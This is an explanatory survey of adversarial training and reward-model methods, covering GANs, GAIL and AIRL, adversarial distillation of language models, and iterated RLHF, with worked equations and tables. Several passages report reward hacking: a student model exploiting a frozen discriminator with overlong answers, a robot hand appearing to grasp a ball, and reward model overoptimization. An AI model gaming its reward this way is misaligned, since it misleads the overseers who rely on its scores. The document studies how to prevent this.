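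They conclude that filtering matters more than the choice of reward. But the filter executes each program, so even the filtered training runs that rewarded agreement had an outside check on their tasks. R-Zero's filter has no such check because it relies on how often the solver's answers agree with each other.

Programs can't check the responses to some requests, such as those for advice or a short story. For these, a 2024 method called eva generates new prompts and scores the responses with a fixed reward model. *J-Zero* (2026) instead trains a judge along with the setter and the solver. A setter can widen the range of prompts a model practises on, but it can't correct the mistakes of a fixed reward model.

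## Generative adversarial networks and adversarial imitation

No program can check whether a picture looks like a photograph, but a collection of photographs provides examples for comparison. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal used such a collection as the outside check in a contest between two neural networks, which they called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator makes pictures, and the evaluator, called a discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. Researchers later replaced the photographs with recordings of expert behaviour and then with written answers.

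### How the two networks train each other

The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture, G(z). The discriminator, D, takes a picture x and estimates the probability, D(x), that it is real. Both train on one objective, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is an average over real pictures and the second over generated ones. Suppose the discriminator scores real pictures at 0.9 and generated ones at 0.2. The objective is then log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33. If the generator improves until its pictures score 0.6, the objective falls to log 0.9 + log 0.4, or −1.02.

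Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The discriminator receives a batch of real pictures and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts its weights to raise the objective.
2. The generator makes new pictures and adjusts its weights to lower the objective, while the discriminator's weights stay fixed.

In the second step, the training algorithm calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the discriminator's score. This gives the generator a direction in which to change each picture, which is much more information than a single reward per picture. Nobody has to label the pictures by hand, because the program keeps track of which ones came from the collection.

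### Why the finished discriminator can't rank anything

For a fixed generator, a short calculation gives the best possible discriminator. Write p_data(x) for the probability of picture x among real pictures and p_gen(x) for its probability among generated ones. The part of the objective that depends on the score for x is:

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x))

Its slope with respect to D(x) is p_data(x)/D(x) − p_gen(x)/(1 − D(x)). The slope is zero, and the expression is at its maximum, when:

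D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

If a kind of picture makes up 3% of the real collection and 1% of the generator's output, the best discriminator, D*, gives it a score of 3/4. The generator gains by making more such pictures, which lowers their score. The game reaches equilibrium when p_gen equals p_data for every picture, because D* is then 1/2 everywhere and the generator has nothing left to gain. The objective at that point is log ½ + log ½, or about −1.39, the lowest value the generator can reach against the best discriminator.

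Unlike a chess network, which can still judge positions after training, the discriminator of an ideal GAN ends up giving every realistic picture the same score, so it can't rank them. For a picture that would appear in neither the collection nor the generator's output, the formula gives 0/0, so training doesn't determine a score. In practice, training stops well short of equilibrium, and the discriminator keeps some ability to tell good imitations from bad ones.

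### Vanishing gradients and mode collapse

Early in training, the discriminator can easily spot generated pictures. The second term of the objective is then almost flat, so the generator barely learns, which is another case of disengagement. The discriminator computes a raw score and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. When a generated picture gets probability D, the original objective pushes its raw score up with strength D. The usual fix is to have the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which pushes with strength 1 − D:

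| Discriminator's estimate that a generated picture is real | Push from original objective | Push from replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The replacement gives the generator the strongest training signal when it is doing worst, and it doesn't change the equilibrium. It doesn't help if small changes to the picture have no effect on the raw score. The later Wasserstein GAN replaces the probability with an unbounded score and limits how quickly that score can change between similar pictures. This gives the generator a useful direction for improvement even when its pictures look nothing like the real ones.

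A generator can also learn to make only a few kinds of picture, a failure called mode collapse. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why ordinary training encourages it. The generator does best against a fixed discriminator by producing only the picture with the highest score, so every update moves it part of the way towards that picture. The discriminator then learns to give that picture a lower score, the generator moves to another, and this cycle can repeat forever.

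Metz and colleagues demonstrated this with points on a plane instead of pictures. The real points formed eight clusters in a circle. An ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster and never covered more than one at a time.

Their remedy, called unrolling, accounts for the discriminator's response when updating the generator. Before each generator update, the program simulates several further discriminator updates. It then calculates how a change to the generator would alter those updates and the resulting score. Moving all the outputs to one point no longer earns a good score, because the simulated discriminator has already lowered its score for that point. With ten simulated updates, the generator's outputs covered all eight clusters.

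In a larger test, the real pictures each combined three handwritten digits, which gave 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many of them the generator produced, on average:

| Simulated discriminator updates | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

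Unrolling helped in both cases, but the size of the discriminator mattered more. Each simulated update also adds computation.

People who look at only a few samples can easily miss mode collapse. Metz and colleagues point out that dropping rare kinds of image usually makes samples look better, since the generator can use all its capacity on the common ones. Human judgement of sample quality, the usual test at the time, therefore favoured generators that had lost much of the variety in the data.

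GANs produced many of the most realistic generated images of the late 2010s, although collapse remained a problem. The developers of BigGAN, a leading model of 2019, let it collapse late in training and used a version saved before that point. By 2022 diffusion models had overtaken GANs. They learn to remove noise from images a little at a time, and their basic training has no opponent, so they avoid the failures that come from training two networks against each other. Some other image systems still use discriminators as components.

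### Imitating behaviour

Recordings of someone performing a task can take the place of the photographs. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from them, trains a policy to predict what the expert did in each situation. The policy's errors compound. For example, a driving program that drifts slightly off course reaches a position the expert was never in, where it has no example to copy and is more likely to make another mistake. Even if its error rate stayed at 1% per step, only 37% of its 100-step drives would be error-free (0.99¹⁰⁰).

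Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's behaviour to infer a reward under which the expert does better than other policies, and then trains a policy to earn that reward. It evaluates whole runs, so it avoids compounding errors, but many versions have to retrain the policy each time they adjust the reward.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a way to skip the reward. They describe a policy, π, by its occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action a in each state s:

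ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and the sum counts visits to that state, giving later visits less weight because γ is below 1. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward and then training a policy on it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. A penalty on complicated rewards determines how closeness is measured. Without the penalty, the two occupancy measures match exactly.

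An exact match would be a poor goal in practice, because a few recordings leave out most of the situations an expert could handle, and the policy would have to avoid all of them. Their method, GAIL, instead uses a discriminator to measure the difference:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces new runs.
2. The discriminator learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the expert's.
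3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, with a higher reward for behaviour that the discriminator takes for the expert's.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the policy's imitation becomes harder for the discriminator to detect as the policy improves.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on simulated control tasks with varying numbers of demonstrations, and it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. The experts were policies trained on the true reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, so their demonstrations were good and more consistent in quality than recordings of people would be.

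GAIL learns a policy but does not produce a reusable reward. At equilibrium, its discriminator outputs 0.5 "in all cases", according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). For this reason, another survey, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), does not fully classify GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

### Recovering a reward that lasts

A different kind of discriminator can keep what it learns. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, start from a common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, that experts usually choose good runs but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a run τ falls exponentially with its cost, c(τ):

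p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of cost makes a run about 2.7 times less likely.

An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole ratio p_data / (p_data + p_gen). But when the generator is a policy, a program can often calculate the probability, q(τ), that it would produce a given run. Finn and colleagues put this known number into the formula, so the discriminator has to learn only the cost:

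D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ)) / Z] / [exp(−c(τ)) / Z + q(τ)]

"A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models" (Finn et al., 2016) proves that training a GAN is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning, when the discriminator combines a learned cost function with the generator's probability density for each trajectory. The discriminator's output still goes to 1/2 at equilibrium, but the optimal cost function depends only on the expert's behaviour, so it can still rank trajectories after training ends.

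The next problem is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Suppose a robot on a track has two buttons, A to go left and B to go right, and the expert always drives to a charger at the right-hand end. "Pressing B is good" and "being at the charger is good" both explain this. If someone swaps the buttons, a robot maximising the first reward drives away from the charger, while one maximising the second still drives to it.

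Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, tries to find the second kind of reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives its discriminator as:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The state after the action is s′, and g is the reward to be reused. The function h accounts for progress, such as moving closer to the charger. Over a whole run, its terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so h doesn't change which policy is best. Separating h from g keeps progress from distorting g.

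If the true reward depends only on the state, and the designer restricts the learned reward g to the state as well, g recovers the true reward up to a constant. This guarantee also assumes that each action has a fixed result and that the expert's behaviour fits the model of mostly good choices. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced AIRL, reports experiments in which the learned rewards still worked after the environment changed.

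The condition that the reward depend only on the state is hard to apply to conversation. If the state is a user's question and the action is the whole reply, such a reward gives every reply to that question the same score.

### What is typical and what people prefer

All these methods treat resemblance to the data as success. Suppose people answer some kind of question carefully 30% of the time and carelessly 70% of the time, perhaps because they are busy. A generator is learning to imitate them, and at the moment it answers carefully 60% of the time. The best discriminator gives these scores:

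- Careful answers: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.33
- Careless answers: 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4) = 0.64

Careless answers score higher, so training makes the generator more careless. This happens even if everyone prefers careful answers, including the people who wrote the careless ones. The scores depend on how the generator's habits differ from people's:

| Generator's share of careful answers | Score for careful | Score for careless | Training favours |
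|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.64 | Careless answers |
| 45% | 0.40 | 0.56 | Careless answers |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.44 | Careful answers |

The discriminator gives careful answers higher scores only when the generator produces fewer of them than people do. Its scores are correct in every row, because it was trained to recognise typical human answers, not good ones.

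A lasting reward of the kind Finn and colleagues describe doesn't solve this. Their formula assigns a higher reward to whatever people do more often, so careful answers receive log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, less reward than careless ones. Unlike an ordinary discriminator, this evaluator can still rank the two after training, but it ranks them in the wrong order because the assumption that people usually choose what is better is false here.

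A generator that can't reproduce all the variety in the data may do worse still. Finn and colleagues note that adversarial training tends to make such a generator concentrate on part of the data, whereas ordinary imitation spreads its output over all of it. If the generator could give only one kind of answer, it would match people best by always giving careless answers.

Collecting answers only from careful people would fix the problem in the example, but someone would then have to decide who is careful. Labelled examples of poor answers or preference pairs, in which people say which of two answers is better, would also supply the missing information.

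### Language models that imitate a stronger model

GANs are hard to train on text because a word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can, so the training algorithm can't calculate which small changes would improve the text. Language-model versions instead either use the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning or have no separate discriminator.

SPIN, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, took the second approach. In each round, a frozen copy of the model writes answers to questions that people have already answered. The current model then learns to raise the probability of the human answers more than that of the copy's answers, with both changes measured relative to the frozen copy. The updated model writes the answers for the next round. Ideally, this process stops when the model gives each answer as often as people do, so the model would also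 learn to be careful 30% of the time.

In more recent work, the real data often comes from another model. A company may want a small, cheap model that answers like a large commercial one, but can see only the large model's text, not the probabilities behind it. The usual method is to train the small model, called the student, to reproduce the large model's answers word by word. *SODA* (2026) describes this method as simple, stable and widely adopted.

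Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained the student against a discriminator instead. Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which had answered about 200,000 prompts. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra part that outputs a score. For each prompt, it learns to score the teacher's answer, y_t, above the student's, y_s, by reducing this loss:

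−log σ(D(y_t) − D(y_s)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher than the student's, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. Reward models often learn from human comparisons using the same formula, but here the label records only which model wrote the answer. The student writes eight answers to each prompt and learns from their scores through GRPO. Both models first train on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, then train against each other for two more.

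GPT-4o judged the results by comparing each answer with one of its own, so a score of 50 means equal quality. The table gives scores on 500 held-out prompts for students from the Qwen2.5 family, on a test where the teacher scored 51.7:

| Student's size | Before training | Copying the teacher's answers | Training against a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
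| 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

On three other sets of prompts, adversarial training improved all the students, while copying the teacher helped some only slightly and made others worse. In almost all comparisons, human raters also preferred the adversarially trained student's answers in more than half of cases and the alternative's in fewer than 30%.

Part of the gain may come from longer answers, since judges may give them some credit for extra detail. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. A good imitation would have stayed close to the teacher's length.

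### What happens when the discriminator stops learning

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator needs to keep learning. They trained one on a fixed student's answers, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. A discriminator that kept training did not break down this way over thousands of steps, although the student's answers still became longer than the teacher's.

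This is fairly direct evidence that retraining an evaluator can prevent severe reward hacking. Retraining worked because the discriminator had the teacher's answer to every prompt. When the student began to write far too much, its answers were longer than the teacher's, so the discriminator could learn at its next update to score long answers lower.

The two models also had to stay evenly matched. Without the discriminator's initial training, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it reached by copying. Without the student's initial training, it scored 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the discriminator telling the student's responses from the teacher's too easily. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

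Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved what the best discriminator of this kind learns. Apart from a constant for each prompt, its score for an answer is:

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

The careful-and-careless example therefore also applies here. If the teacher answers carefully 30% of the time and the student 60%, careful answers score log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 and careless ones score log(0.7/0.4) = 0.56.

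The formula also shows why the reward is unstable, since it changes whenever the student does. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B otherwise, while the latest student does the reverse. The best scores for A and B are then 2.77 apart. The gap falls to 2.01 if half of the discriminator's training data comes from recent versions of the student that gave A half the time. The discriminator still favours A but reacts less to the student's latest change.

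Ma and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learned only from its newest answers. With two students, three judges and four sets of prompts, the pool improved the score in all 24 combinations, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average depending on the student and judge. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once instead of six times. Training against past opponents stabilised the contest here, much as it did in simulated sumo and StarCraft.

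In their tests, the original method, adversarial training without the pool, beat copying by between 0.1 and 2.4 points on average, so its advantage can be very small.

### Learning to reason from expert answers

A discriminator that outputs only a number may miss the difference between a correct solution and a plausible one. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, replaced it with a critic that reasons in writing before it decides. The critic reads a question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy, and says which is the expert's or declares a tie. A single language model plays both roles and learns from both. In the maths experiments, the rewards were:

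| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic should name an answer only if it has more than a 55% chance of being right. Without a tie option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be random. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time.

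Cai and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the example solutions. DeepMath is a set of about 103,000 maths problems with known answers. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 published poems, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them, and GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the published one:

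| Training method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems preferred to the expert's, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Copying expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Exact answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | Not available |

The critic performed nearly as well as an exact checker on Countdown and achieved over half of the checker's gain on DeepMath. The best other method without a checker rewarded the model for reasoning that made the expert's answer more likely, and it reached 49.3% on DeepMath.

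Maths suits imitation particularly well because the expert answers are correct, so what is typical of the expert is also what people want, unlike in the careful-and-careless example. The critic also sees the expert's answer beside the policy's, without knowing which is which, so it can often judge a solution by whether the two agree. Cai and colleagues also used an exact checker to choose which saved version of each maths model to test, so the complete procedure still relied partly on one.

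The critic remained useful after training because the policy never matched the experts. At equilibrium, where the policy matches the experts, an ideal discriminator would choose at random. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Cai and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

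| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before deciding | 35.9% |
| Critic sees only the latest answers | 35.4% |

The last change, removing the store of all the policy's past answers, did the most damage. In the full method, half of the critic's practice comes from this store. Without it, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic declared a tie every time, which stopped the policy from learning.

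Poetry training was less stable even with the store of past answers. The rewards of both policy and critic rose and fell repeatedly. Scores on separate test prompts also fluctuated but improved overall. Cai and colleagues don't know how much of this instability reflects real disagreement about what makes a good poem. The critic writes an explanation of each verdict in ordinary language, but they could not extract a stable set of standards from these explanations. The critic may also favor very different answers at different points in training.

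## Reward models trained on human comparisons while the policy learns

By comparing outputs, people can supply the information about preferences that a discriminator lacks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a policy and a reward model together, with people as the outside check. The policy was the generator, and it controlled a simulated robot or played a video game. The reward model was the evaluator, and it learned to predict which of two clips a person would prefer. Three processes ran in parallel:

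1. The policy acted and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward.
2. A program chose pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person said which was better, called them equal, or declined to compare them.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

Training a reward model on human comparisons while the policy learns is less adversarial than hide-and-seek, because the reward model is not rewarded when the policy fails. But the policy moves towards whatever behaviour the reward model overrates. When people then compare clips of that behaviour, their answers correct the mistake, so the policy's progress determines what the reward model learns next.

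### Turning comparisons into scores

The reward model gives each output a number, whereas people only say which of two outputs is better. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, connects the two. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The chance that A is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the gap matters, as in chess ratings. Christiano and colleagues scored a clip by adding up the predicted rewards for every moment in it.

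To train the reward model, an algorithm reduces −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

| A's lead over B | Predicted chance that a person picks A | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Training on a comparison raises the chosen output's score relative to the other's in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If P was already 98%, this factor is only 0.02. A reward model therefore learns little from comparisons it already predicts well, much as a policy learns little from tasks it has mastered.

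Reward models trained on human comparisons use the same loss as discriminators that compare a student's answers with a teacher's, but preference labels give a different result in the careful-and-careless example. If people prefer a careful answer to a careless one 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the careful answer scores log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, higher. This gap doesn't depend on how often people or the policy write carefully, and it remains the best one after training ends.

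### Comparing the policy's newest behaviour

Christiano and colleagues hid the true score from the policy in standard robotics tasks and Atari games, then used it to measure the results. They also taught three behaviours that had no built-in score:

| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true score |
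| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Learned most games, but never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a hopping robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of labelling |
| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the game |

Contractors made the comparisons for most of the standard tasks. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. People judged less than 1% of the policy's behaviour. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

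Christiano and colleagues also tried simulated labels that always followed the true score. On most Atari games, training with human labels often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated labels, perhaps because people made mistakes or disagreed. But in a driving game, people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and the policy trained on their labels did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the true score.

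"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether the timing of labels mattered by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The policy then often performed badly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies repeated the same shots endlessly. The labels were simulated, so human error can't explain the failure. The reward model had been trained only on early behaviour and had learned only part of what earned points, and training then optimised the policy for that part.

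Fresh labels matter most when the policy's behaviour is changing quickly. Christiano and colleagues collected labels quickly at first and halved the rate each time the amount of training doubled. They also trained three reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Inventing behaviour for people to judge

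Waiting for the policy to make a mistake is a poor way to learn about rare or dangerous situations. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead generated behaviour for people to judge. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment, using random actions. It then searches for an imagined run, τ, that maximises:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

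Here p(τ) is how likely the run is according to the model of the environment, and λ controls how realistic the run must be. J measures how useful a label would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it:

| What J favours | Why a label would help |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among several reward models | The label is likely to change their predictions |
| High predicted reward | It exposes behaviour that the reward model overrates |
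| Low predicted reward | It adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which are otherwise scarce |
| Distance from runs already labelled | It covers situations that the other searches miss |

The search for high predicted reward directly tests for reward hacking. Adv-RM, a later method, trains a policy to perform a similar search for language models.

Disagreement between reward models is a better guide than uncertainty alone. ReQueST measures how far each model's prediction is from the group's average using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If one model gives a step a 90% chance of being good and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is 0.37. If both predict 50%, as they should for a coin flip, the disagreement is zero.

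A user labels every step of each invented run as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward models are then retrained, and the search starts again. In one experiment, the policy had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started beside the goal and far from the trap during training, but near the trap in the final test. Reward models trained on the policy's real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their policies failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe position, and its policy never entered one.

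Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that ordinary behaviour would miss the trap. It therefore shows what the method can do, but not how often people would need it. A car-racing game gave a fairer comparison because training and testing used the same starting conditions, and ReQueST again did better. A program supplied the labels in all their tests, and real people might struggle to judge strange invented behaviour. The best setting of λ also varied, since the navigation test needed unrealistic runs while the racing game worked best with runs that were possible under the model of the environment.

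### Keeping a language model near its starting point

Training a language model from human feedback usually starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. This model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose between them. A reward model trains on these choices, and then the language model trains against the reward model. In the simplest version, people label answers only once, so the reward model trains only on the kinds of answers the starting model wrote.

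To limit the damage, engineers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models would write that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model writes an answer 1% of the time and the current model writes it 8% of the time, the natural log of the ratio is 2.08, so a β of 0.1 lowers the answer's score by 0.21. Averaged over the current model's answers, the log term is the KL divergence from the starting model, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more.

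### When a higher score means a worse answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can move before its answers get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, and trained the policies against these smaller models.

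Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward, R, followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. In both cases, R starts at zero, rises, and then falls while the learned reward model's score keeps rising.

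The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the true reward is a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b × exp(a/b − 1). The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in charts, so this example uses round numbers. Let a be 1 and b be 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The KL divergence there is known exactly, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives:

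| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, choosing from more answers makes the selected answer worse on average. For reinforcement learning with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = e², or about 7.4, where the true reward is 1.48.

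Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

In one of the paper's examples, a small reward model scored answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, it scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored one about a tornado highest. The reward model's score for the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the true reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions don't follow the formulas closely, however. Out of 30,000 answers, the top one was about a pothole and had a slightly higher true reward than "A sponge".

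Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to two causes. Any imperfect score contains random error, so choosing the highest-scoring answer partly favours answers whose scores were raised by error. Quality then improves more slowly than the score, but this shouldn't make it decline. The decline probably comes from answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were better in every labelled example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

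Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward fell less when the policy was optimized against them. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many different labels improved results, while training on the same labels four times didn't. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far but didn't improve the true reward at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

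Their experiment also leaves out the error people sometimes make of choosing what only looks right, which more labels can't fix. They cite as an example a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

### Collecting new labels after each round

If a policy stops after a short distance, people can label its latest answers, a new reward model can train on them, and the policy can continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final reward is:

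R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The gain over a single round is b × d × log k. In the example above, with d at 7.4, four rounds would raise the true reward from 1.48 to 3.53. This assumes a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once rounds became too short, since otherwise adding rounds would raise the reward without limit.

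Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL divergences. For most versions of the method, the improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in all versions.

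Reward models trained on every round's labels did best, partly because by the fourth round they had four times as many labels. But reward models trained on only the newest labels also did much better than those from the first round, with the same number of labels. This is good evidence that labeling the policy's current answers helps.

Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far takes more compute. Over four rounds, the reward models process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 batches of labels, compared with 4 if each uses only the newest batch. Averaging the reward models from different rounds took less compute but was less effective, although combining their scores worked nearly as well as training on all the labels when the reward models were larger.

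Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round kept any bad behavior it had learned, and better reward models often couldn't correct it. In Gao and colleagues' calculation, the policy keeps moving further from the original model, so Wolf and colleagues' results don't directly test that formula.

Repeated labelling can also fail. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes one person's attempt to improve a music-writing model with about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds, from November 2019 to January 2020. The trained model's pieces won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. There were probably too few ratings, since some of OpenAI's text tasks had needed up to 60,000. The policy could also easily produce poor pieces that the reward model scored highly.

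The price of labels depends heavily on the task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Labels cost more for long answers, which take longer to read, and for specialised ones, which experts must check. CoRe, a later method, avoids this expense by retraining its judge without new human labels.

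### Getting more from old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the original labels but changed how much each one counted. Their method gives more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to write:

weight = (π(A) / π₀(A)) × (π(B) / π₀(B))

If the policy has become three times as likely to write answer A and twice as likely to write answer B, the comparison between them counts six times as much. These ratios can become very large for long answers, so in practice Ackermann and colleagues greatly shrink the differences between them. They retrain the reward model with the new weights, train the policy further, and repeat.

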